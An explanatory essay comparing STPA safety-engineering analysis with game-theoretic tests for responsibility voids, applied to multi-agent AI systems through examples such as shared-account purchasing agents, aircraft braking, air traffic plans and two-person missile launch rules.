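# STPA hazard analysis as a guide to finding responsibility voids in multi-agent AI systems

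## What the two kinds of check look for

A responsibility void is a harm that several agents bring about together and that none of them could have ruled out alone, whatever the others did. Many papers call it a responsibility gap. Logicians look for voids by describing a group's decision as a game, which specifies the players, each player's choices and the outcome of every combination of choices. They then try to prove that, for each harmful outcome, at least one player could have ruled it out. A void check is a proof of this kind, made on a model before the system runs.

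Safety engineers use a method with a similar aim, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts work out who controls each danger in a system, what those controllers can see and whose authority counts. Its users include aircraft makers, car companies and hospitals.

The two traditions developed separately, and both now extend to AI. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) offers its theorems as a design principle for multi-agent AI systems. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company that lets a coding agent work on its own software.

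### Where void checks come from

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) separates two situations in which philosophers worry about missing responsibility. In one, whatever did the damage lacks moral standing, as with a small child, an animal and, very often, an AI system. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) describes an example from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, in which a program learns to recognise lung cancer in images of biopsies. Its makers guard closely against missed cancers but much less closely against false alarms, which can do a patient great financial and emotional harm. Nobody can sensibly blame the program, and Matthias doubted that the old ways of assigning blame to people would fit such cases either.

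In the other situation, everyone involved may be a competent adult, and the problem comes from how their choices combine. For example, a committee may reach a bad decision for which no individual member is responsible. Void checks deal only with this collective problem. They apply in much the same way to AI agents, because the result depends on what each participant could have brought about, which can be determined whether or not the participant is a fit target for blame.

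Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees coined the term "responsibility voids" in 2011. Their later article *Voids or Fragmentation* defines a void as an outcome of several people's actions for which none of them is responsible. On their account, a person is responsible only if they can act on intentions and tell right from wrong, contributed causally to the outcome, and had a reasonable way to avoid contributing. A person can meet this last condition without full control over the outcome, as long as another course of action had a smaller chance of contributing. In their simplest example of a void, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. Each picks one of two equally likely places, they pick differently, and they miss each other. Neither had a choice that made missing the other less likely, so neither is responsible.

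Philosophers have disagreed from the start about how often voids occur. Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, explain the dispute using a hiring committee of three. The members vote separately on whether a candidate is a good researcher, is a good teacher and will do her share of administration, and they invite her if she wins a majority on all three. Each member votes no on a different criterion, so she passes every vote two to one and is invited, although every member would have rejected her based on their own ballot alone. The philosopher Philip Pettit took cases like this to be voids. Braham and van Hees disagreed in 2011, arguing that any member could have done more to keep her out by voting no on everything, sincerely or not. They concluded that voids arise only under conditions too restrictive to matter much. Duijf and Van De Putte agree with them about this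 committee but prove that other voting procedures of the same family do produce voids, even when members may vote insincerely.

Later work on game models uses a stricter test. It starts from the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed this principle in 1969 and thought it had counterexamples. Mohsen and Naumov list a series of papers, beginning with Bulling and Dastani in 2013, in which "could have done otherwise" means having a strategy to avoid the harm no matter what the other agents do. A strategy is a rule for what an agent does at each point where it acts.

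Under the stricter reading, the hiring committee that Braham and van Hees had cleared contains a void. If one member votes no on all three criteria, the other two can still vote yes on all three, and the candidate still gets her invitation. No member could therefore have guaranteed a different result. Both verdicts are correct, because Braham and van Hees check whether each person did what they could, while the later authors check whether anyone could have prevented the outcome.

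The later question is surely more useful to a safety engineer, since a plant can explode even when everyone in it is doing their best. But on this reading voids are ordinary, so finding one does not by itself show that somebody designed the system badly. Naumov and Tao point out that when a three-member committee decides by secret majority vote, no member is ever individually responsible for the outcome.

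In Mohsen and Naumov's example of a physical harm, each of three factories borders two of three lakes and must dump a load of pollutant into one of those two. Two loads in the same lake kill its fish. The factories choose without knowing what the others have chosen. Whatever one factory does, the other two can both use the lake they share, so no factory can guarantee that all the fish survive. The argument doesn't depend on anyone's character or intentions, which is why a void check can be a matter of proof. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, distinguish checking a given design for voids from finding out which kinds of design can avoid them and from constructing designs that do.

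### Accidents with nothing broken

STPA has a more practical origin. Nancy Leveson was a new computer science professor when an engineer at Hughes Aircraft called her because he was struggling with a torpedo project and with what he called "software safety". Around 2000, after watching engineers apply the standard methods to software with little success for about twenty years, she decided that the foundations of those methods were wrong. The methods treat an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, the weakened tank bursts under pressure, and fragments injure someone. If accidents work like that, engineers can prevent them with stronger parts and barriers between the links.

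*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) replaces the chain with a model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. A system stays safe as long as something enforces constraints on its behaviour, such as a minimum distance between aircraft or a maximum temperature in a reactor. Accidents come from inadequate enforcement. Control can fail because a part breaks, but it can also fail while every part does exactly what its designers specified.

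The Mars Polar Lander is the standard example. The spacecraft had to shut down its descent engines as soon as it touched the ground, which sensors in its legs were meant to detect. According to *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This behaviour was known, but the software requirements omitted it. The software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres up. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) explains that the vibration stayed within its design limits, the sensors sent the signal they were meant to send, and the computer responded as specified. The lander hit the surface at about 50 miles an hour. A less expensive failure involved the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled cars parked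 on moving ferries, and the ferries came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

STAMP takes its vocabulary from control engineering. A controller is a person, team, program or AI agent that makes purposeful decisions to keep a process within limits. Feedback is the information that the controller receives from that process. The controller's process model is its representation of the state of the process, which feedback keeps up to date. A thermostat has a very small process model, little more than the current and desired temperatures. An oil refinery's manager needs a much larger one that includes the condition of the safety equipment and the training of the staff. The lander's computer crashed the spacecraft because its process model wrongly represented the spacecraft as being on the ground.

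Control theory also lists four things any controller needs, which Thomas takes from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby: a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe its state, and a model of it. Thomas reads the second as including the appropriate authority, so a manager who sees a problem but is not allowed to act on it fails this condition, as does one with no means of acting.

STPA turns this picture of accidents into a procedure for use before one happens. It has four steps:

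1. Analysts and stakeholders name the losses they refuse to accept, draw the boundary of the system, and identify the hazards, meaning the states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions.
2. The analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, the processes they control, and the commands and feedback that pass between them.
3. They take each command in the diagram and work out when giving it, withholding it, mistiming it or holding it for the wrong length of time would lead to a hazard.
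4. They write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act in one of those dangerous ways, or why a safe command might have no effect.

### Where the two methods meet

An STPA and a void check look for many of the same faults. The simplest is a harm that no controller is responsible for preventing. Leveson lists "unassigned responsibility for safety" among the ways control breaks down, and gives the example of a rocket launch that lost a Milstar military satellite because of a typing error on a data tape. Each testing group assumed that another group was running the software with the real tape, but none was. In their study of AI companies, Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents named nobody for some important control actions, including the authority to pause a system. In a game, the equivalent fault is an outcome that no player had a strategy to prevent.

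Both methods also expose a controller without adequate feedback. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators sent a command to a valve and saw an indication that it had worked when it had not. The indicator tracked the valve's power supply rather than its position. Naumov and Tao make the same point with an example in which Alice holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob picks. One of the straws will always give Bob the result he wants, so he can in principle get it, but he cannot see which straw it is. It would be absurd to blame him for pulling the wrong one. Naumov and Tao therefore argue that a strategy should count only if the agent knows how to carry it out, which is close to the engineers' requirement that a controller be able to observe what it controls.

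The third fault on the engineers' list is unclear authority, and here the two kinds of check are less alike. Leveson warns of ambiguity wherever two controllers act on the same process or on neighbouring ones. A game model cannot represent that ambiguity directly, because whoever writes it has to state which player moves at each point and what follows from each move. The writer must therefore settle or hide any doubt about who is in charge before the check begins. The check can still find authority so divided that nobody holds enough of it. If two departments each believe that the other has the final say, someone has to find that out by asking them.

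### Where they part

The deeper difference is what counts as covering a harm. An STPA analyst asks whom the design has made responsible for preventing a hazard, and whether that controller has the commands, feedback and authority to do it. Someone running a void check asks who could have guaranteed prevention, whatever everyone else did, and the game they analyse leaves out assigned responsibilities. Philosophers draw a related distinction between looking back to find who answers for a harm and looking forward to settle who has a duty, which Da Silva takes from Stephanie Collins. STPA is about duties, while a void check takes a test that philosophers devised for looking back and applies it to harms that have not happened yet.

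Two examples from Jiang and Naumov show that the two kinds of check can disagree in either direction. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if a clemency board and the governor both support it. Suppose that both refuse, and a DNA test later proves the prisoner innocent. A review that checked only whether roles were assigned would find nothing missing, since each body had a defined role and power. The formal test would find a void, because neither body could have prevented the execution on its own when the other's refusal was enough for it to go ahead.

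The other example happened to Naumov's uncle, who braked at a yellow light and was hit by a lorry that was too heavy to stop in time. The model has two agents, each of whom can brake or drive on, and the vehicles collide whenever the uncle brakes. Under this model, the uncle is responsible for the collision because he could have guaranteed safety by driving on, and the lorry driver is not. Traffic rules usually place the responsibility on the driver behind, who has a duty to keep a safe distance. The model's result is strange largely because the model starts when the light turns yellow, with the lorry already too close. If it started a minute earlier, the lorry driver could also prevent the collision by hanging back. An analyst asking who was supposed to keep the vehicles apart would probably have thought of that, but someone checking the game as written has no reason to.

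### Three purchasing agents

Both methods can be tried on a much smaller case, in which three AI purchasing agents, A, B and C, share an account holding $10,000. Each agent decides whether to place one $6,000 order and cannot see the others' choices. The harm is an overdraft, which occurs whenever two or more agents order.

One $6,000 order leaves $4,000 in the account, but two come to $12,000 and three to $18,000, either of which would overdraw it. An inspector who looked at the agents one at a time would see three programs making purchases within the balance. A logician could write the case down as a game straight away, since it already has players, choices, a limit on what each player can see and an outcome to avoid. An STPA analyst would have to ask the account's owners who is responsible for keeping it in credit, because so far nobody has that job.

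## Defining the harms and assigning responsibility for them

An STPA analyst studying the three purchasing agents would first ask what the account's owners stand to lose. Once the stakeholders have agreed on what to prevent, the analyst would ask who controls what. This order also suits a check for responsibility voids, because the check covers only the harms included in the model. If a harm is left out, the check will pass even if nobody could have prevented that harm.

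### From losses to constraints

Leveson and Thomas (2018) suggest listing the stakeholders, asking each what they value, and restating each answer as a loss. Someone who values a working fleet of aircraft, for example, will want to avoid losing an aircraft. Losses can also include deaths, a failed scientific mission, unhappy customers or a leak of sensitive information. The stakeholders can rank the losses, and the analysts record any decision to leave one out.

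Whether a loss happens often depends on things the system's designers don't control. When a nuclear plant releases radioactive material, the number of deaths depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest city. The plant's engineers have some control over the release but none over the wind. Leveson and Thomas therefore draw a system's boundary around the parts its designers have some control over, and define hazards as states of the system within that boundary. A release is a hazard even when the wind carries the material away from everyone, because in different wind it would kill people.

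Beginners often write down the cause of a hazard instead of the hazard itself. A hydraulic leak is only one of many reasons an aircraft might fail to stop, and an analyst who starts from the leak may never think of the others. Normal states don't belong on the list of hazards either. An aircraft in flight can crash, but it has to fly to do its job. Leveson and Thomas also warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the purpose of the list is to define what "unsafe" means. They find that seven to ten hazards are usually enough.

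Logicians could use this distinction. If they mark the release as the harmful outcome in their game, they can leave the wind and the city out of the model. This also makes the test stricter, because a mayor who could evacuate the city in time might be able to prevent the deaths, but only someone with power over the plant could prevent the release.

The analyst then turns each hazard into a constraint, mostly by restating it as the condition that must hold instead. If the hazard is that aircraft fly too close together, the constraint is that they must keep a minimum distance apart. Other constraints state what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. For example, if two aircraft do get too close, someone or something must detect it and keep them from colliding. Constraints don't specify equipment at this stage, because writing "install a collision avoidance system" would mean choosing a solution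 before considering the alternatives.

### From constraints to duties

Leveson and Thomas use the wheel brakes of an airliner to show how each item leads to the next. They start with the hazard that an aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. Preventing this means controlling how the aircraft slows down, speeds up and steers, so they split the hazard into smaller ones under those headings. Slowing down can go wrong in three ways. The aircraft might not slow enough, it might brake unevenly and swerve towards something, or it might brake during takeoff after V1, the speed beyond which there may not be enough runway left to stop. The corresponding constraints are:

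- SC-6.1: After landing or abandoning a takeoff, the aircraft must start slowing within a set time and at no less than a set rate.
- SC-6.2: Uneven braking must not cause a loss of directional control or take the aircraft off the runway, taxiway or apron.
- SC-6.3: The aircraft must not brake after V1 during takeoff.

The analysts next decide which parts of the aircraft will enforce these constraints. Wheel brakes and reverse thrust can both slow an aircraft. In the example, the wheel brakes have two controllers, the flight crew and a computer called the Brake System Control Unit (BSCU), which can brake automatically on landing. The analysts give each controller responsibilities and note which constraints each responsibility serves.

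| | Holder | Responsibility | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-1 | Wheel brakes | Slow the wheels on command from the BSCU or the crew | SC-6.1 |
| R-2 | BSCU | Apply the brakes when the crew ask for it | SC-6.1 |
| R-3 | BSCU | Pulse the brakes in a skid | SC-6.2 |
| R-4 | BSCU | Brake automatically after a landing or an abandoned takeoff | SC-6.1 |
| R-5 | Flight crew | Decide when the aircraft needs to brake | SC-6.1, SC-6.3 |
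| R-6 | Flight crew | Choose automatic, normal or manual braking | SC-6.1 |
| R-7 | Flight crew | Set up the BSCU and its automatic braking beforehand | SC-6.1 |
| R-8 | Flight crew | Watch the braking; if the BSCU malfunctions, disable it and brake by hand | SC-6.1, SC-6.2 |

The responsibilities determine which control actions each controller needs. To choose when and how to brake (R-5 and R-6), the crew needs a manual brake. To prepare the BSCU (R-7) and deal with a malfunction (R-8), they need a way to arm, set and disarm it.

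Identifying the feedback takes an extra step, because the analysts first ask what a controller would have to believe to act correctly. To pulse the brakes in a skid (R-3), the BSCU needs a process model that includes whether the aircraft is skidding, which it can infer from wheel speeds. To brake automatically (R-4), it has to detect a landing or an abandoned takeoff. Weight-on-wheels switches can indicate a landing, and the throttle lever angle can indicate an abandoned takeoff. The crew need reports of BSCU faults so they know when to take over.

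Because each responsibility refers to a constraint, an analyst can also start from a constraint and use the table to find who is responsible for it. Seven of the eight responsibilities serve SC-6.1, but only R-5 serves SC-6.3. This is a little odd, since the BSCU can also apply the brakes, and Leveson and Thomas later list automatic braking during a normal takeoff as one of its unsafe control actions. Yet none of the BSCU's own responsibilities refers to SC-6.3, and neither does the crew's duty to watch for malfunctions. Leveson and Thomas may just have kept the example short. On a real aircraft, an analyst who noticed this gap would want to know whether it was an oversight.

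The table also shows how STPA differs from a void check. Leveson and Thomas ask what each controller must do so that together they enforce the constraints, whereas a void check requires that some controller be able to do so alone. The braking example would probably pass both tests, because the crew can bypass the BSCU and brake by hand, provided the model treats the brakes as working equipment and not as another player who might refuse. But if a dangerous machine stops only when two operators both turn a key, their duties could together cover the constraint, which would satisfy an analyst at this stage of STPA. The same design would fail a void check, because neither operator can stop the machine if the other does nothing.

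### Control, influence and obedience

The analysts arrange the controllers and what they control in a diagram in which height represents authority. Each controller sits above whatever it controls, so commands point down and feedback points up. To draw the diagram, the analysts must decide who controls whom, which is harder than it sounds when the parties are people or organisations.

For example, a pilot who declares an emergency can make air traffic controllers clear a runway immediately, but this doesn't put the pilot above them in the diagram. The pilot has influenced what they do, much as a high temperature reading can cause a fan to switch on. For Leveson and Thomas, control means making purposeful decisions to achieve a goal, usually while supervising whoever carries them out. Air traffic controllers have the goal of keeping many aircraft apart and the authority to give pilots instructions.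 Pilots have final authority over their own aircraft, but they don't manage the airspace.

An arrow from one controller to another means only that the design includes a way to send instructions, not that the recipient will obey them. For example, instructions from air traffic control may never reach the flight crew, or the pilots may ignore them, and sometimes pilots should ignore them to keep the flight safe. Analysts examine these possibilities in the later steps of STPA.

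Mistakes about who controls whom usually have little effect on the results of STPA. An analyst who labels a command as feedback will miss a scenario when examining commands, but will find the same scenario when examining feedback.

In a game model, the verdict on responsibility can depend on whether agents obey instructions. If the logician assumes that pilots always follow instructions, an air traffic controller can guarantee that two aircraft stay apart. If the pilots are players who may disobey, the controller can't guarantee this. Authority itself plays no part in the calculation. If declaring an emergency always got the runway cleared, the pilot would have a way to prevent a collision there, whatever the official chain of command. Logicians who take their players and moves from a control structure therefore have to add assumptions about obedience, which the diagram leaves open by design.

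### Reviewing the diagram

Some faults become obvious as soon as someone draws the diagram. A controller may have commands to give but no feedback to base them on, or feedback may go to someone who can't do anything about it. Several controllers may also be able to send one component conflicting commands. For less obvious faults, Leveson and Thomas provide a list of things to review. Apart from some advice about clear labels, it asks analysts to check that:

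- every physical process has at least one controller;
- the responsibilities, traced back to the constraints, contain no gaps or conflicts;
- each controller has the control actions that its responsibilities require;
- each controller has the feedback that its responsibilities require.

The last check can wait if the design is still too vague to show what feedback there will be. The first check also has exceptions, since Leveson and Thomas say that a process without a controller is often a mistake but not always. Sometimes a controller can't act on a process directly, but can act on a second process and watch what happens to the first. A process with no controller above it is therefore a reason to ask the designers why, and they may have a good answer.

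In a void check, a void in the model remains a void even if everyone involved knows about it and accepts it. On the other hand, an analyst using the engineering list can find a gap in the responsibilities even when several people could easily have prevented the harm, because nobody had told any of them to.

### An air traffic system on paper

*Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) cites a defence industry estimate that 70 to 80% of the decisions affecting safety are made in the early concept stage. At that point, engineers may have no design to review, only a concept of operations, which is a prose document describing what the system will do and who will take part. Fleming and Leveson developed Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to analyse such documents.

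Analysts using STECA identify losses, hazards and constraints as they would in STPA. They then go through the document passage by passage. For each one, they ask what the passage is about and whether that thing acts as a controller, as a process under control, as a sensor, or as an actuator, which turns a command into a physical effect. They also write down why they classified it that way. Each passage adds a piece to a control loop, and the analysts eventually join the loops into a control structure. They examine this structure for three classes of fault:

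- Responsibilities may have gaps or conflicts. Nobody may be responsible for a constraint, or a controller may have some other goal that is incompatible with it.
- A control loop may be incomplete, because the controller lacks a proper goal, a way to act on the process, or feedback about how the process is changing.
- Controllers of the same process may be poorly coordinated, so that they send inconsistent commands or have different beliefs about its state.

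Fleming and Leveson tried the method on Trajectory-Based Operations, a US Federal Aviation Administration plan to manage air traffic with much more automation. Each aircraft would follow an agreed path through space and time that computers had worked out in advance. One passage in the plan describes how to check whether an aircraft is keeping to its path by monitoring its sideways position, height, progress along the route and timing. The passage mentions monitoring both in the aircraft and on the ground, so Fleming and Leveson put two sensors in their model and built a control loop around each.

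STECA requires at least one controller to be responsible for preventing each hazard. In the plan, air traffic controllers had to keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart en route, which satisfied the requirement for that hazard. But they also had to make sure that aircraft kept to their agreed paths. Fleming and Leveson found that a single action could fulfil this second duty while breaking the first. If an aircraft has strayed and something else is now in the way, ordering it back to its path creates a risk of collision.

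The constraints added in response give separation priority over conformity in every procedure, algorithm and display. Air traffic controllers should not order an aircraft back to its path if that path has a conflict and the system can't produce a new path in time. If the separation and conformity alerts go off at once, the separation alert should be more prominent.

A void check might well miss this conflict, depending on how the logician defined the harms before starting the proof. Suppose that another aircraft is blocking the path, no new path is available, and pilots always do as they're told. The logician lists lost separation and departure from the path as two separate harms. The air traffic controller can prevent lost separation by sending the aircraft elsewhere, and can prevent departure from the path by sending it back. The check passes because someone can prevent each harm, although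 nobody can prevent both. If the logician had instead listed a single harm, that at least one of these happens, the same situation would contain a void.

Fleming and Leveson compare their findings with an earlier safety assessment of the same plan that used more traditional methods. For a mistake by air traffic controllers while entering a change to a path, the earlier assessment gave the cause as "Human error" and relied on safeguards such as the pilot having to accept the change. The STECA analysis explains why a competent person might issue a dangerous instruction, which gives designers something to change. The method's inventors made this comparison, using selected examples from one plan. It's good evidence that STECA produces more specific advice, but it doesn't show whether that advice prevents more accidents.

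### Six ways an assignment can go wrong

A separate group of researchers, mostly in Britain, has studied responsibilities in organisations that rely on computers. *Responsibility Modelling for Risk Analysis* (Lock, Storer and Sommerville, 2009) defines a responsibility as a duty to achieve, maintain or avoid some state of affairs, within the norms of the organisation and of society. Under this definition, someone can fulfil a responsibility without achieving the intended outcome. For example, a doctor who follows the correct procedures may have done their duty even if the patient dies.

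In *Models for Responsibility Assignment*, the software engineer Ian Sommerville distinguishes causal responsibility, which is for doing something, from consequential responsibility, which is for answering for it. A caretaker may have to check every two hours that a building's doors are locked, while the security officer takes the blame if an intruder gets in. An automated component can hold causal responsibility, but only a person, a role or an organisation can hold consequential responsibility. In Sommerville's scheme, an AI agent can be responsible for monitoring a bank account, but a person or organisation has to answer for it if the account is overdrawn.

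His diagrams show who holds each responsibility, and he uses them to look for six weaknesses:

1. Unassigned responsibility means that nobody has a critical task, often because the designers thought only about normal operation. When Lock, Sommerville and Storer, in *Responsibility Modelling*, drew a diagram of the flood plan for Carlisle in northern England, they found that no agency had the job of collecting information about evacuees.
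2. Duplicated responsibility means that several agents each believe a task is theirs and each carry it out. In Sommerville's example of an investment club, both the treasurer and the chairman can trade shares for the members. If they don't coordinate, both might make the same purchase.
3. Uncommunicated responsibility means that a role includes a task but the person in the role doesn't know. A school might make its deputy head responsible for testing the fire alarm, for instance, and forget to tell the new deputy.
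4. Misassigned responsibility means that the holder lacks the skill or resources for the task. In British elections, party officials guard against corruption by keeping their own tally of the votes, which usually comes within 5 to 10% of the result. In the 2007 Scottish elections, machines scanned the ballots too fast for anyone to keep a tally, and the officials realised this only once the count had begun.
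5. Responsibility overload means that someone has more duties than they can carry out. At the same elections, returning officers had to rule on far more doubtful ballots than usual, partly because the scanners misread folds in the paper as stray lines. They kept their other duties, and in many places the count slowed down.
6. Responsibility fragility means that nobody can take over when the holder of a critical task is unavailable. Only the treasurer of the investment club manages its cash account, so the members might get no report if he fell ill.

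Misassigned responsibility is the closest of these to a void, because the person assigned the job can't do it. If nobody else could have done it, there is also a void.

Some of the remedies also work against each other. Sommerville's remedy for fragility is to give a critical responsibility to more than one agent. The investment club did this with share trading so that decisions would never have to wait, which created the risk of duplicate purchases.

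Sommerville's longest example is a hospital where he and his colleagues observed how staff allocated beds. Ward nurses had to update a database whenever a patient left, and an admissions secretary used the database to find beds for new patients. The database was rarely accurate, because nurses put patients before paperwork and made updates late or not at all. Some nurses also left empty beds off the database on purpose, to keep them for patients they were expecting. They knew that the hospital might cancel a routine operation, such as a knee replacement, to free a bed for someone else.

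A diagram of who was responsible for what would have shown nothing missing. The problem was partly one of authority. The manager in charge of bed allocation had authority over the admissions secretary but not over the nurses, who reported to a nursing director. Sommerville recommends comparing the responsibility and authority structures, because people who report to one manager but do a task under someone else's authority may receive conflicting demands. If they put their manager's instructions first, they may not do the task properly.

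Conflicting duties were a serious danger in the air traffic plan but did some good at the hospital. The bed manager, a former nurse, knew what the nurses were doing. When the database showed no free beds, she phoned the wards or walked round the hospital to look for one, then discussed with the nurses whether to release it. Even the administrators accepted that this was often the best way to balance patients' needs against the hospital's. If an analyst had found the conflict in a diagram and removed it by making the nurses update the database at once, patients might have been worse off.

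The researchers learned this by spending time on the wards. Sommerville considers such observation the best way to find out who is really responsible for what, but he admits there is rarely enough time or money for it. People find their own responsibilities hard to describe, and some organisations would rather not write down who takes the blame. Diagrams also go out of date. For these reasons, he values the diagrams mainly as a basis for discussion. *What's my role?* (2024) extends this kind of modelling to safety-critical systems that use AI, and its two worked scenarios also reveal gaps and conflicts.

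### Who keeps the account in credit?

The purchasing agents are a much smaller example. Their owners would probably name two losses, overdraft charges and going without goods they need. If they named only the charges, the safest design would be one that never bought anything. The hazard is that the agents commit more money than the account holds. The bank's response lies outside the system's boundary. The constraint is that the agents' orders must not total more than $10,000.

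The control structure has three controllers side by side, all acting on the same account. Each can place an order or hold back, and each has responsibility for its own order. The review list gives these results:

| Check | Result for the purchasing agents |
|---|---|
| Does the account have a controller? | Yes, it has three. |
| Does any responsibility cover the constraint? | No. Each agent has its own order, and nobody has the total. |
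| Do any responsibilities conflict with the constraint? | Yes, if each agent is supposed to buy its goods. Two orders already come to $12,000. |
| Do the controllers have the control actions they need? | Only for their own orders. None of them can stop another agent's order. |
| Do they have the feedback they need? | Only for their own orders. None of them can see what the others choose. |

The account has plenty of controllers, so it passes the check that sounds most relevant. The gap appears only when someone traces the constraint back to the responsibilities and finds that none refers to it. Leveson and Thomas point out a similar gap in their sample chart of an engineering company. Four controllers on the same level are supposed to coordinate projects among themselves, but the chart doesn't make anyone responsible for coordination, and the job would hardly suit the company's president.

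Instructing each agent to keep the account in credit would not be enough to prevent an overdraft, even though the constraint would then have three responsible controllers, which more than satisfies STECA's rule. Each agent would still see only its own $6,000 order and a balance of $10,000. All three could conclude that they were following the instruction, place their orders and overdraw the account by $8,000.

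The owners could instead make agent A alone responsible for the total. That would make it clear whose job it was, but Sommerville would call the responsibility misassigned, because A can cancel its own order but can't see or stop the orders B and C place.

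## Testing whether anyone could have prevented the harm

It is easy to see that agent A can't keep the shared account in credit, because only three agents are involved and each makes one choice. When dozens of agents act in turn, finding out whether any of them can prevent a given harm requires a calculation. Naumov and Tao give one for agents that can see everything that has happened so far. The calculation must be stricter for agents that can see less.

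### Working backwards from the outcomes

The calculation uses a decision tree. At each decision point, one or more agents choose an action, and their combined actions determine which branch the process follows. The branches eventually lead to end points, where the process stops with an outcome. Naumov and Tao allow two outcomes, yes and no.

One of their examples is the two-person rule for launching American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. If the President orders a launch, two officers at the launch site must turn their keys at the same moment. The keys are 12 feet apart so that one person cannot turn both. The tree has two decision points, one for the President and one for the officers. It has three end points: the President gives no order, at least one officer does not turn their key, or the missiles launch.

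To find out where a particular agent can guarantee a particular outcome, an analyst works backwards:

1. Mark every end point that has the outcome.
2. Look for an unmarked decision point where the agent has an action that leads to a marked point whatever the others do. Mark that point too.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to mark.

For one of the officers and the outcome "no launch", two of the three end points start with a mark. At the officers' decision point, this officer can leave the key alone and reach a marked end point whatever the other officer does, so the decision point also gets a mark. Both of the President's options now lead to marked points, so the start of the tree gets a mark too. The officer can therefore guarantee from the outset that there will be no launch.

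For the outcome "launch", only one end point is marked at the start, and no other point gets marked after that. An officer who turns a key still depends on the other officer, and a President who gives the order depends on both.

| | Can guarantee no launch | Can guarantee a launch |
|---|---|---|
| President | Yes, until giving the order | Never |
| Each officer | Yes, until turning the key | Never |

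An agent is responsible at an end point if the path to it passed through a decision point where that agent could have guaranteed the other outcome. A void is an end point at which no agent is responsible. A design is void-free if none of its end points is a void. When the check covers only specified harms, only the end points where those harms occur count.

An agent can be responsible even if it gained the power to prevent the harm only after others had acted. Mohsen and Naumov also consider a version of their three polluting factories in which the factories dump their loads in a fixed order, each knowing what the earlier ones did. The third factory can save all the fish only if the first two have used different lakes and left empty a lake that it can reach. If it can save the fish and doesn't, it is responsible. Six of the eight possible sequences kill fish. The third factory is responsible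 in two of those six, and the other four are responsibility voids.

### Wrongful action and wrongful inaction

If the missiles launch, the President and both officers are responsible, because any of them could have prevented it, but nobody is responsible if the missiles stay in their silos. Suppose an enemy has attacked the United States with nuclear weapons and the President fails to order a retaliatory strike. The President isn't responsible for the missiles staying in their silos, because either officer might have refused to take part. If the President does give the order and one officer doesn't turn a key, that officer isn't responsible either, because turning it would have achieved nothing without the other key.

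The two-person rule therefore passes a void check if the harm is a launch but fails if the harm is a failure to launch. More generally, any rule that lets each of several people stop an action leaves no void when the action turns out to be wrong, but it can leave one when the mistake was to do nothing.

Shi (2024), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, finds the same pattern in a real clemency case. In 1984 a Montana court sentenced Barry Beach to 100 years without parole for the murder of 17-year-old Kim Nees. The case became controversial, partly because of the lack of direct evidence, and in 2014 Beach's attorney petitioned for clemency. As in the death-row example, clemency needed the support of both a state board and the Governor. If they released a guilty man, both would be responsible, because either could have kept him in prison. If the board turned down an innocent man, nobody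 would be responsible, because neither could have freed him alone.

Thomas's STPA worksheet has separate columns for giving a command and withholding it, which reminds analysts to consider both kinds of mistake. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* illustrates this with a chemical reactor that is hazardous if it contains catalyst while no water is flowing through its condenser. Withholding the command to open the water valve can create this hazard, and giving a command to add catalyst while the water is off would also create it.

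An analyst who reached "turn the key" on such a worksheet would find a blank box for not turning it, and would probably ask the stakeholders whether a failure to retaliate is one of their losses. Drawing a decision tree doesn't prompt that question. But the analyst can still leave the worksheet's box empty if the stakeholders never listed that loss.

The public documents of AI companies have the opposite imbalance to the missile rule. Carlucci and colleagues found that the documents named a controller who could temporarily widen a model's deployment before an audit, but none who could narrow it. The companies may have given someone this power without publishing it. If they haven't, a deployment that goes on too long is hard to prevent.

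### When either outcome could be the harm

A designer might want somebody to be responsible whether or not the launch happens. Naumov and Tao prove that a design achieves this if and only if every path through the tree contains a decision point where a single agent can force either outcome. They call such an agent a dictator at that point and the whole design an "elected dictatorship". Different agents can be dictators on different paths, and earlier choices determine which one gets that power.

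A responsibility void can remain even when one path has a dictator. Naumov and Tao imagine a US Senate in which two senators vote by secret ballot and the Vice President breaks ties. After a tie, the Vice President can force either result and is responsible for the outcome. When the senators agree, nobody is responsible, because neither senator could have forced the opposite result and the Vice President had no say.

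An elected dictatorship can also be hard to recognize. In another example, a university dean can decide a question personally or pass it to a committee of three, which votes in secret. The dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides, because the dean could have forced either answer at the start.

Half of the theorem is easy to prove. If a path passes through a point where an agent could force either outcome, that agent could have prevented the outcome that occurred and is therefore responsible for it.

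The other half also depends on the fact that two agents can't guarantee opposite outcomes at the same point. If Alice could guarantee yes while Bob could guarantee no, both could carry out their plans, and the process would have to end in yes and no at once.

Suppose a void-free design has a path with no dictator. Somebody is responsible at the end of this path, so somewhere along it an agent could force an outcome. At the first point where any agent can do so, suppose Alice can force yes. She isn't a dictator, so she can't also force no.

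Suppose Alice follows her plan for yes from this point on. At each step, she still can't force no from at least one of the possible next points. If she could force no from all of them, she could already have forced it a step earlier. The process can therefore run all the way to yes without Alice ever gaining the power to force no. Nobody else gains that power along the way, because Alice can force yes throughout. Nobody had it earlier, because this was the first point where anyone could force an outcome. No single agent could therefore have prevented this yes, so the design has a void, which contradicts the assumption that it has none.

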